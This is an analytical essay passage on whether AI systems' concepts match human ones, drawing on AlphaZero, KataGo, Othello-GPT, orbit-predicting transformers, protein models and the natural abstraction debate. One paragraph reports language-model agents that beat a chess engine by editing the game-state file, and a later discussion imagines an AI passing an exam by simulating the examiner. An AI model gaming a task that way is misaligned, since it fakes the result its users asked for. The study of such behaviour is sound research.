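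Above the level of the rules, an AI's concepts can differ from human ones in more ways. KataGo misjudges rings of stones in positions unlike those it trained on, and it appears to leave the concept of superko unused. A network can also lack a human strategic concept if it can win without one, though the Go results don't clearly establish a case. AlphaZero, meanwhile, seems to have some concepts that grandmasters lacked. Fixed rules don't guarantee that people could learn all such concepts, but tablebases don't show that any are unteachable, because they may contain no concept to teach.

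The rules also close a game's domain only in theory. Gwern made this point too, arguing that chess exists in the real world only as particular implementations and that a player might win through a software bug. Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that some general language-model agents, when asked to beat a strong chess engine, altered the file that recorded the position instead of outplaying the engine. For these agents, the domain included the computer as well as the board. The first attack on KataGo was milder because it followed the computer rules and exploited a difference between them and the way people usually score a game.

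The Go programs show that closed rules don't force every strong player to think like a person, since a network can play far better than any human without fully sharing a concept as basic to Go as life. But KataGo's concept of life would have looked human in a test on ordinary games, and McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero only on positions from human games. So closed rules may still have made it likely that the researchers would find familiar concepts in AlphaZero, which would weaken their finding as evidence about general AI.

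## How much of the likeness comes from inputs that humans designed?

AlphaZero receives chess positions already divided into kings, pawns and castling rights. If this division made AlphaZero's concepts look human, some of the likeness that McGrath and colleagues found came from the designers and not from the game.

The evidence from networks with other kinds of input is mixed. One that received only lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the board, so the basic objects of a game needn't come from the designers. Another predicted the orbits of planets well without learning Newton's law of gravity, and a later study attributed this largely to how its designers had encoded the planets' positions.

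### What AlphaZero receives

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes the input and the output in detail. Twenty-one grids capture a chess position:

| What the grids record | Number of grids |
|---|---|
| The player's own pieces, one grid per type | 6 |
| The opponent's pieces, one grid per type | 6 |
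| How often the position has already occurred | 2 |
| The colour of the player to move | 1 |
| Castling rights | 4 |
| Moves played so far | 1 |
| Moves since the last capture or pawn move | 1 |

The input includes 14 grids for pieces and repetitions for each of the last eight positions, plus seven other grids, for a total of 8 × 14 + 7 = 119. The designers also orient the board to face the player whose turn it is, so that player's pawns are always in the same grid and advance in the same direction.

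People designed the output as well. For each of the 64 squares, the network gives a probability to 73 kinds of move by a piece on that square. Of these, 56 are moves in a line (up to seven squares in each of eight directions), eight are knight's jumps, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. This makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 moves, most of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

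Besides the types of piece, this coding specifies which player each piece belongs to and how a knight jumps. The layers combine neighbouring squares, so AlphaZero doesn't have to learn which squares are next to each other. It still has to learn most of what chess books discuss, such as how much a rook is worth and when a king is in danger.

AlphaZero's input is sparse compared with those of earlier chess programs. NeuroChess used 175 hand-made features, and Giraffe's input included the least valuable attacker and defender of every square. Designers still use much the same coding as AlphaZero's. The system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has the same 12 grids for pieces, but it omits the grid for the colour of the player to move and records recent moves by their start and end squares.

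AlphaZero's strength doesn't seem to depend on the details of how the game is represented. Its designers report that training "worked robustly for many reasonable choices". When they replaced the structured output for chess with a flat list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. However, they measured how well the program played, and two networks could play equally well with different concepts. Also, a "reasonable" choice of input is presumably one that makes sense to people.

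### What the raw-input control can rule out

McGrath and colleagues ran a control that compared how easily a probe could read a concept from the raw input and from layer 10. When the concept is much easier to read from layer 10, the control rules out the simplest objection, that the probe is only reading the board.

Some concepts are already present in the input. The number of pawns a player has, for example, is the sum of the entries in one input grid. A probe can recover it from the raw input and from every layer, before or after training, so finding it in AlphaZero is no evidence that the network learned anything.

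The control can also make a concept look more like the network's own work than it is. With the usual piece values, the difference in material is

1 × (own pawns − opponent's pawns) + 3 × (own knights − opponent's knights) + … + 9 × (own queens − opponent's queens)

This difference is a weighted sum of entries in ten of the input grids, so a linear probe could recover it perfectly from the raw board. But McGrath and colleagues penalised their probes for using many inputs, and with that penalty the probes could predict the difference only after the network was trained. They infer that the later layers encode it compactly, so the network repackaged information that the input already held in a simple form.

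A more serious limitation is that the control compares the layers with the input using only one way of encoding the board. Suppose that giving the network a separate grid for each type of piece pushes it towards concepts based on piece types, such as king safety. King safety would then be hard to read from the raw input and easy to read from layer 10, just as it would if the network had learned the concept from the game alone. Using an untrained network as the baseline doesn't solve this, because it receives the same grids.

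One test would be to retrain AlphaZero with the 64 squares in a fixed but random order. The input would contain the same information, but squares that touch on a real board would no longer be neighbours in the grid. If the probes did equally well, the board's layout couldn't be the source of the human concepts. Both training runs that McGrath and colleagues compared used the usual layout.

### Learners with different cameras

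An input can also shape a learner's concepts by leaving information out. Alfred Harwood, a critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis, imagines two learners with the same goals and the same freedom to explore the same world. They differ only in that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the learner with the colour camera develops the concept "blue". Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to blame the camera rather than conclude that colour is an unnatural concept. But that reply would limit the hypothesis to learners with similar senses.

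Harwood argues that the hypothesis needs further conditions, including similar surroundings, similar limits on memory and computing, and similar goals. To show why goals matter, he describes a grid of 36 squares that a learner can turn black or white. One learner scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores points for a white rim and a black middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "middle", although their inputs are the same. Harwood thinks that with all these conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

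One of several people who replied to him pointed out that deaf-blind people learn the concepts other people have, sometimes by feeling a speaker's face, and that humans learned physics despite their limited senses. A capable learner with a black-and-white camera could similarly hold coloured filters in front of the lens and find that objects differ in a way it had missed.

Another reply was that a system could in principle do without natural concepts, for example by simulating every particle, but it would need exponentially more computing or data. On this view, there is a distinct set of natural concepts, and a narrow system will typically use some of them. Two narrow systems with similar senses and goals will tend to use the same ones. A third person changed the game so that both learners play on the same grid. Each then has to predict what the other will do, so each needs the other's concepts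 as well as its own.

The filter reply applies better to a general system than to AlphaZero, which can't seek out new instruments. AlphaZero doesn't need them, because its input grids contain the complete state of the game, unlike the images available to the learner with the black-and-white camera. If AlphaZero's inputs made its concepts more human, they did so through the form in which they presented the game. The most useful comparisons are therefore with networks that received information about a world in some other form.

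### A board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on games written as lists of moves. The model only had to predict a legal next move.

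In the Othello network's input, each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc had its own arbitrary symbol, and the network began with a random list of numbers for each symbol. The input did not include a board or indicate that C4 is next to B4, that there are two players, or that discs change colour. This is far less information than AlphaZero receives.

After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues showed that it hadn't simply memorised the games by training another copy without any that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

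In this network, linear probes found the board only after Nanda changed their labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". The earlier evidence came from nonlinear probes, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe may itself have computed the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, met this worry with linear probes, which are too simple to compute the board. With the new labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. To see why the labels matter so much, let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the colour of a disc is

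colour = m × t

If the network represents m and t, a linear probe can calculate only a weighted sum of them, which can't give their product. It can identify empty squares but does no better than chance on the colours of the discs. Since about half the squares are empty over the course of a game, the probe should be right about 75% of the time, as Nanda and colleagues found.

They also confirmed that the network uses its internal board by editing it. To flip a disc, they pushed the activations towards "mine" for that square and then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it.

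The Othello-GPT result makes AlphaZero's input look less like something humans imposed. AlphaZero's designers separated the player's pieces from the opponent's and turned the board to face the player to move. Othello-GPT learned to divide the pieces into "mine" and "yours" on its own, although people usually describe an Othello board in black and white. This is probably because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in those terms, so the network has to learn it only once.

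Later studies have confirmed that networks recover the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a representation of the board appears even in networks with one layer and one attention head. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned two versions of the rules at once. For one pair, the network kept a single representation of the board and added a small separate feature for cases where the rules conflict. For another pair, the network kept its representation of the standard board in ambiguous games, while its representation of the alternative degraded.

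Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model. When trained on all the random games, each model made an illegal move its top choice less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to about 3% to 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. The researchers also mapped one model's activations onto another's and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, which seems too generous. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and with that many random games, the models' top choices were still illegal 24% to 38% of the time. The activations also came from the last layer, where they may be similar just because the models predict similar moves.

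The networks may also rely on their internal board less than the probes suggest. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. It may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so any shortcuts don't completely replace it.

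Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which concepts a trained network falls back on when it has to learn a new task from a few examples. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to every possible board, trained the network a little further on some examples, and looked at its answers for other games. They repeated this with many random assignments and calculated two scores:

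respecting the board = how often two games with the same board get the same answer

distinguishing boards = 1 − how often two games with different boards get the same answer

A network that gave every game the same answer would score perfectly on respecting the board but 0 on distinguishing boards. One that generalised from the board would do well on both. The Othello networks instead tended to group games by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed. They therefore made only partial use of the concept of the board in the new task, although Othello-GPT clearly uses it to predict moves.

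Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network can learn by itself the equivalent of the piece grids that AlphaZero was given as input. But it had no reason to learn strategy, because its training games were random and nobody rewarded it for winning. We still don't know whether AlphaZero would have developed a concept of king safety from a list of moves.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on solar systems simulated using Newton's laws. Given the positions of each planet and its sun at regular intervals, the transformer learned to predict the next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't trained on.

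They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. If the network had predicted orbits by using something like this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict forces elsewhere. Its predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted them, the result bore no resemblance to Newton's, and it changed with the part of the data they used.

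A network that learns only to predict positions may not need Newton's law, which seems to be missing here. Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without it. He described each planet's path as an ellipse but had no law of force that explained why.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol, much as Othello-GPT had a symbol for each square. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than intervals on opposite sides of the solar system, so it had to learn from data which intervals were close together.

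The network learned only roughly which coordinate each symbol stood for. A linear probe that predicted a planet's coordinate from the network's learned numbers for the symbols had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud that kept the order of the four quarters but lost most of the detail within each. Without an accurate distance between a planet and its sun, the network can't calculate a force that depends on that distance.

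In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues measured how this problem depends on the coding:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. This may be part of the reason why arbitrary symbols did so little harm in Othello, which has only 60 of them.

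Liu and colleagues then made three changes. First, they gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions had similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well, because small errors build up as the network predicts one position from another. Second, Liu and colleagues corrected for this by adding noise to the positions during training. With these two changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

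The last change was to let the network use only the most recent positions. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) − GM r(now) / |r(now)|³ × Δt²

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the sun's pull. With a short enough memory, the network can't fit a curve to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to work out the pull. Liu and colleagues report that it came to represent Newtonian forces.

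This is the clearest case in which the designers' choices determined which concepts a network formed. Depending on those choices, the same kind of network, learning about the same sort of motion, could end up with a poor map of space, Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple and general, and none of the changes includes the law of gravity. But they gave the network a short memory because they already knew that Newton's equations depend only on the recent past. If AlphaZero's designers made similarly well-informed choices, those choices could have led it to human concepts even if the designers never described one.

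### Proteins and photographs

Biology allows a test with data that people did much less to prepare. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by filling in letters that researchers have hidden. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) examined one such model, ESM-2, which receives only these strings. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once, and compared the features with biologists' annotations of the same proteins.

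In a single layer, up to 2,548 features closely matched known biological concepts, such as sites where a protein binds to another molecule. These features covered up to 143 concepts. When Simon and Zou compared individual neurons with the annotations, they found at most 46 matches in a layer, covering 15 concepts. They also found features that responded to consistent patterns but matched no annotation.

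The matches are good evidence that a model can learn human concepts from input that isn't already divided into them. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because biologists often annotate a protein by comparing its sequence with those of better-known proteins. So the model and the annotations may both reflect the same regularities in the sequences.

The unmatched features are candidates for extra concepts, but biologists may already have a concept even if the database has no annotation for it. Simon and Zou used features to find annotations missing from the database, so some features are unmatched only because the database is incomplete. To show that a feature is an extra concept, researchers would have to show that it captures something about proteins that biologists don't already know.

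Image classifiers are a better-established case of AIs using patterns that people miss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to another category. They then labelled each photograph with its new category, so one that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

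When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they always moved a photograph's label to the next category on the list, so every label looked wrong to people. A classifier that relied on what people see would have learned to give the wrong answer every time, but this one was still right 43.7% of the time. The slight alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict what is in an ordinary photograph.

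The classifiers and the people had the same pixels, and people had supplied the categories, but the classifiers also relied on features that people don't use. This supports Harwood's point that learners need more than the same input to form the same concepts. Unlike the classifiers, people didn't learn to see by sorting small photographs into ten categories, and they have little use for a pattern that vanishes when the light changes.

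### When the input is text

AlphaZero's designers gave it six types of piece for each player. A language model's training text contains many thousands of words, most of which stand for human concepts, and its sentences show how those concepts are related. A model that predicts text well has to track what people mean by "chair" or "debt", much as the two learners on Harwood's shared grid need each other's concepts. A general system that learns from text therefore probably starts out closer to human concepts than AlphaZero did.

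If AlphaZero's human concepts came partly from its designers, they are weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A general system trained on text might still share at least as many of our concepts, because people supply far more of them in text than in the grids AlphaZero takes as input. But that likeness would come from the text rather than from the cause assumed in the argument from narrow to general AI, and it might not survive a change in training.

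Even when models learn from text, human concepts have limited influence. Yuan and Søgaard compared models that had first learned from ordinary language with similar models that started from random settings. After training on 200,000 random games of Othello, the models with language experience were worse at choosing legal moves in all seven comparisons. Flan-T5's error rate was 45% with language experience and 21% without it. The difference disappeared when the models were trained on the full set of games. Although people have written a lot about board games, concepts learned from text apparently gave the models no head start with unfamiliar symbols.

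Text can also be a poor form for some kinds of information. A language model receives text as tokens, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the problem they found with coordinates may affect any training that uses tokens. A system could learn a very human concept of a planet from reading and still represent a table of planets' positions badly.

Training on outcomes may loosen the connection further. If developers reward a system only when its program runs or its proof is correct, the reward doesn't favour reaching the result through concepts that people share. The system could keep the human concepts it learned from text wherever they work well, and add others or gradually change the ones it has. AlphaZero is mildly reassuring, since it learned only from the outcomes of its games and still formed many human concepts. But it worked in a closed domain, and its human-designed input already divided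 the board into pieces.

A robot that learns from raw camera images and the forces on its joints would get no words or ready-made pieces as input. The results for image classifiers suggest that it would pick up patterns people don't notice, and the results for planets suggest that it might predict its surroundings well without learning our explanation of them. But thousands of features in protein language models match concepts that biologists already had, which is a reason not to assume that the robot would share none of our concepts.

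## Should broader capability push concepts apart or together?

Training raised AlphaZero's skill from random play to a superhuman level without adding any breadth. People who argue about whether more capable AIs will have stranger concepts often treat capability as a single quantity called "power" or "strength", which hides the difference between skill and breadth.

The main arguments for divergence are about skill and the best arguments for convergence are about breadth, so both could be right. A system may find concepts that people lack as it keeps improving at one task, but it may have fewer workable ways to represent the world if it has to do many tasks there. One controlled experiment supports the claim about breadth, but its tasks are all very similar.

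### Olah's curve

A well-known graph by Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, illustrates divergence by plotting how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is. The curve starts high, drops, climbs to a peak near human level and then falls again. Hubinger (2019) published the graph in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, with his own interpretation of Olah's thinking.

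The simplest models are easy to interpret because they are little more than a short list of weights. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Even stronger models have room for crisp concepts. Olah noticed, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Past human level, he expected models to move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". These would be extra concepts, and if they replaced human ones, the human ones would be missing.

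Hubinger suspects that the final drop in interpretability only reflects the limits of a human overseer. If other AI systems helped the overseer, interpretability might keep rising or level off. The system would still have extra concepts, but they would no longer prevent the overseer from checking it.

Others have questioned whether the valley exists. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* cites Nanda's observation that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post raises the possibility that large language models are still in the valley. That would be consistent with the curve but would make it hard to refute, since any model that is difficult to interpret could be placed in the valley.

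Olah replied that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He described an informal pattern behind it. A network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, while one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Larger digit classifiers are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Confused concepts might explain why some models are harder to understand, but those models may also have memorised quirks of their training examples or packed more features into the same neurons. Olah calls this packing superposition and considers it the main difficulty in language models. The pattern may also hold only for vision models, or only for the models he happened to study.

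None of these observations concerns the final drop. They also don't separate the effects of skill and breadth. A digit classifier distinguishes ten categories and InceptionV1 a thousand, so InceptionV1's concepts could be crisper because of its breadth rather than its skill.

AlphaZero is a cleaner test of what happens when only skill exceeds human level. Its skill in chess seems to have added extra concepts without removing many human ones. The curve includes no separate prediction for breadth.

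### Is there only one way past human level?

Olah's curve seems to rest on the assumption that concepts lie along a line, with ours partway along it, so that any AI must pass through them to reach superhuman skill. But specifying a concept takes a great deal of information, so the space of possible concepts probably has many dimensions. An AI needs concepts as useful as ours to match human skill, but it could reach that level, and then exceed it, without ever having human concepts.

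One reason to expect AIs to share human concepts is that the world limits which concepts are useful. Trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, so aliens who paid attention would notice them too. This argument is less convincing for concepts that depend on how human minds work, such as "betrayal" and many of the things people value. However, an AI that has to deal with people will need to predict betrayals, so it has a use for that concept as well. Breadth matters because a chess program has no use for the concept of betrayal unless it also has to do something like negotiate contracts.

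A harder objection to answer is that we would not know about useful concepts people cannot form. Entropy and natural selection would have been useful ideas throughout history, but for most of it nobody had them. This is a good reason to expect an AI to have extra concepts, though it doesn't suggest that the AI would lack common ones such as "tree".

The two sides also disagree about what an AI's mistakes show. If the world determines concepts, an AI with human-level skill should make roughly the same mistakes as people. Image classifiers reach about human accuracy on a standard test, yet they mislabel some ordinary photographs in ways people would not, such as calling a dark, shiny stone a sea lion. A defender of shared concepts can answer that the test is narrow enough for a system to do well with bad concepts. But if the classifiers' concepts were simply worse than ours, they should resemble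 those of small children. If they don't, different sets of concepts can support the same level of skill. The defender can accept this for narrow systems and still expect a wider range of tasks to expose bad concepts.

### A predictor that thinks in quantum fields

John Wentworth developed much of the theory behind the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he tries to identify where he and Yudkowsky disagree, and concludes that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis. As Wentworth reads him, Yudkowsky expects AIs to have alien ontologies, at least where it matters, and expects these to become more alien as the AIs become more powerful. Wentworth bases this reading on a 2022 list in which Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10–20%.

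As an example of such an AI, Wentworth imagines one that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic constituents of matter in modern physics. It can predict what a person will say because its simulation includes the person's body. No step of its calculation uses human concepts such as a person or a promise, though these concepts are not exactly missing, since someone could in principle work out from the simulation where the people are.

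Nobody expects to build this machine, because it would need far too much computation, and Wentworth presents it only as an extreme case. But it shows that it is logically possible for a system to have unlimited skill and breadth without using human concepts. Any argument that breadth leads to shared concepts therefore has to rely on limits to memory and computing.

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a commenter objected that such a capable AI could easily adopt human concepts when it needed them, just as a physicist can solve a school mechanics problem without using relativity. Wentworth answered that it would have no reason to, since it could pass an exam, for example, by simulating the examiner and choosing whichever answers would earn the most marks.

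The commenter then asked why the difference matters if the AI behaves as well as one that uses our concepts. Wentworth replied that the AI would do well at the goal as it represents that goal. Suppose its owners ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. Its concepts of "company" and "accept" could match theirs throughout training and then differ in a situation unlike those in training.

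Another participant said this danger depends on whether a person is present. If someone is watching, the AI can predict that person's actual reaction. Otherwise, it has to use a learned substitute for what the person would have said, and a substitute built from quantum fields might extrapolate very strangely. A critic thought someone could always be present, and argued that an AI trained on text would get constant practice at reading people's opinions out of its simulation. Practice should help in familiar cases, but KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after a great deal of practice at judging groups.

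Yudkowsky's reply to the post was milder than Wentworth's reconstruction. He would not be surprised to find "distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expected a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst match for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example was "easy to understand", a concept that an AI might lack if it experiences nothing like effort, although he thought this one might be general enough to turn up anyway. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

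One objection is that people's values affect what they do, so an AI that predicts people will have to represent those values. A commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes in mathematics, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. An AI could similarly learn what people find easy to understand without finding anything easy itself. If so, the AI's model of people could contain a reflective human concept that its model of itself lacks. That would help people read the concept out of the AI's internals, but it wouldn't make the AI care about it.

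On Yudkowsky's view, the effect of broader capability depends on which abilities a system gains. AlphaZero doesn't need to model its own thinking to play chess, so its concept of king safety is weak evidence about the concepts that worry him most.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the main theoretical reason to expect concepts to converge. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's research, divides it into two claims. The first is that many different learners come to use similar abstractions, meaning summaries that discard most detail and keep what is useful for prediction. The second specifies mathematically which summaries these are.

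A mouse running from a cat shows why different learners might form the same concepts. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because noise soon wipes out any effect the hairs might have on the mouse. The cat's position and direction have more lasting effects, so even an animal with quite different goals would need to track them. If only a few facts about distant things have predictable effects, most learners will need those same facts.

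The hypothesis holds that all learners draw their concepts from a fairly small common pool, though they may not all draw the same ones. One system might track how fast a gear is turning and another its temperature, but neither will track the vibration of a particular atom. The concepts in the pool are also supposed to be roughly separate. Otherwise one system could track the gear's speed while others tracked slightly different mixtures of speed and temperature, and no two systems' concepts would quite match.

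Humans also learn only some of the natural abstractions, so a broad superhuman system might learn many that no person has ever learned. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore supports the weak reading of the argument from narrow to general AI, that a general AI will lack few human concepts. It gives much less support to the strong reading, that the AI will also have few concepts that humans lack.

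The evidence from neural networks is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* cites human chess concepts in AlphaZero as support, but also cites networks with the same design that learned different representations of the same task.

### When is translation guaranteed?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give precise conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable from another's. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. For two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

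mediation: P(X₁ and X₂, given Λ) = P(X₁, given Λ) × P(X₂, given Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that the two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, are independent once Λ is known. Redundancy means that either set alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose someone throws a biased die 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 throws and X₂ the rest. If X₁ contains 150 sixes, we should expect about 150 in X₂. But if we already know the probability of each face, we learn nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁, so the bias mediates between them. The bias is also redundant, because we can estimate it from either X₁ or X₂ alone. This redundancy is only approximate, since an estimate of the probability of a six from 500 throws would typically be off by about two percentage points.

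Other quantities meet only one of the two conditions. We can tell from either batch whether the die favours six, but this doesn't mediate, because the exact bias still connects the batches. The bias combined with the result of the first throw does mediate, but nobody can work out the first throw from the second batch.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, might model the same throws. Alice uses the bias, while Bob may use any latent that fully accounts for the connection between the batches. Bob's latent must then contain everything the batches have in common, including the bias, so Bob could calculate Alice's latent from his own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this works for any natural latent, and that it works approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

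They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob might simply memorise the first batch or the second, since either one accounts for the connection between them. If Alice wants a latent that can be calculated from whatever Bob uses, it must be possible to calculate it from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result depends on the premise that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions of the same observables:

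P(X₁, X₂) in Alice's model = P(X₁, X₂) in Bob's model

A superhuman AI may well break this premise, because better predictions are often what make it superhuman. Suppose Bob is the AI and has noticed that the thrower is about to switch to a technique that halves the number of sixes. The first batch had 150 sixes, so Alice expects another 150 in the next, while Bob expects 75. The theorem no longer guarantees that anyone can calculate Alice's latent from Bob's.

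The theorem still applies to any part of the world about which Alice and Bob make the same predictions, as long as they also divide it into the same X₁ and X₂, even if they disagree about other things. Greater skill can therefore change an AI's predictions so that the theorem no longer covers a concept, but learning about new things need not have this effect if the AI's predictions about the old ones stay the same.

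Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a system has the information needed to work out the human concept, not that the system will use it. If Bob has memorised 500 throws, he could calculate the bias but may never do so. Similarly, the quantum-field predictor could meet the theorem's conditions without using the human concept. Wentworth and Lorell reply informally that a natural latent is the smallest complete summary of what the observations share, so it will often be convenient for a system with limited capacity. They add that many sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also allows extra concepts, because Bob's latent can contain much more than Alice's.

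### More tasks, fewer representations

Another argument for convergence is that adding tasks can narrow the choice of representations that work for all of them. If A is the set of representations good enough for one task and B the set good enough for another, a representation that serves both must belong to their overlap, A ∩ B. Each further task can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. They expect models trained on more tasks and data to converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

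Requiring more skill at a single task should also narrow the options, since a hard goal has fewer solutions than an easy one. But Huh and colleagues warn that systems built for one purpose might not converge. A system that only predicts protein structures can keep using a shortcut that works for nothing else, however skilled it becomes. If it also had to keep a car in its lane, it would need something more general. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, so it doesn't cover AlphaZero.

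The fact that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few is not enough to show that broader capability pushes concepts together. A very large network could keep a separate representation for each task and never combine them. Huh and colleagues answer that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and that this tendency grows with size. Their answer works only if one shared model of the world is simpler than a thousand separate ones, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

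A more serious gap in the argument is that the overlap may not contain human concepts. Our concepts are good enough for people to do many tasks at a human level. If every task demands superhuman performance, the set of concepts good enough for each task shrinks, and for some tasks it might no longer include ours. Broad superhuman systems could then become more like one another and less like us. So the argument supports convergence with people only where human concepts are good enough for the required level of skill. Huh and colleagues also accept that systems with different information can't converge completely, as with Harwood's two cameras.

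*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a version of the claim for a simple kind of task. A system receives noisy observations that depend on a few hidden quantities, such as how much food and water a place offers. Each task is a yes-or-no question about which side of a straight boundary the true values fall on.

Suppose a system must judge whether the amount of food exceeds one threshold and whether the amount of water exceeds another. Both amounts are measured in units of the noise that remains after all the observations. If the system makes the best possible use of its observations and gives a probability of 84% that food exceeds its threshold and 69% that water does, its best estimates must be about 1 unit above the food threshold and 0.5 units above the water threshold. Anyone can calculate these estimates from the answers,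 so the system's internal state must contain them. Without noise, every answer would be 0% or 100% and would reveal only which side of the threshold the amount was on.

In general, an optimal system must encode the hidden quantities if there are at least as many tasks as quantities and the tasks' boundaries run in enough different directions. Vafidis and colleagues also trained recurrent networks and transformers on such tasks, and the networks developed the expected representations.

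The theorem gives good reason to think that a system can't excel at enough varied questions about a few facts without representing those facts. But doing many tasks doesn't always make a system broad. One that answered a thousand yes-or-no questions about food and water would meet the theorem's conditions and still be narrow. The theorem also assumes that all the tasks depend on the same quantities, which may not be true of chemistry and shipping.

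### An experiment with a hidden map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the effect of several tasks while keeping the same world, a map of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small transformers on up to seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks received only an arbitrary code for each city and the correct answers, never the coordinates.

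Networks that learned a single task represented the cities in very different ways. Training on distances produced thread-like patterns, while training on angles produced something like a flat sheet. Networks that learned two or three tasks had much more similar representations, even when they had no task in common. In the later layers, their average similarity was about 0.85 on a measure that is 1 for identical patterns. A network that learned all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable map of the world.

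The single-task networks were also highly accurate, except those trained on the crossing task, which no network could learn when trained on it alone. So the difference between the networks came mainly from breadth rather than skill. This is the most direct evidence that a narrow system may be a poor guide to a broader one. It suggests that narrow systems' concepts could be *less* human than those of general systems, the reverse of the usual worry.

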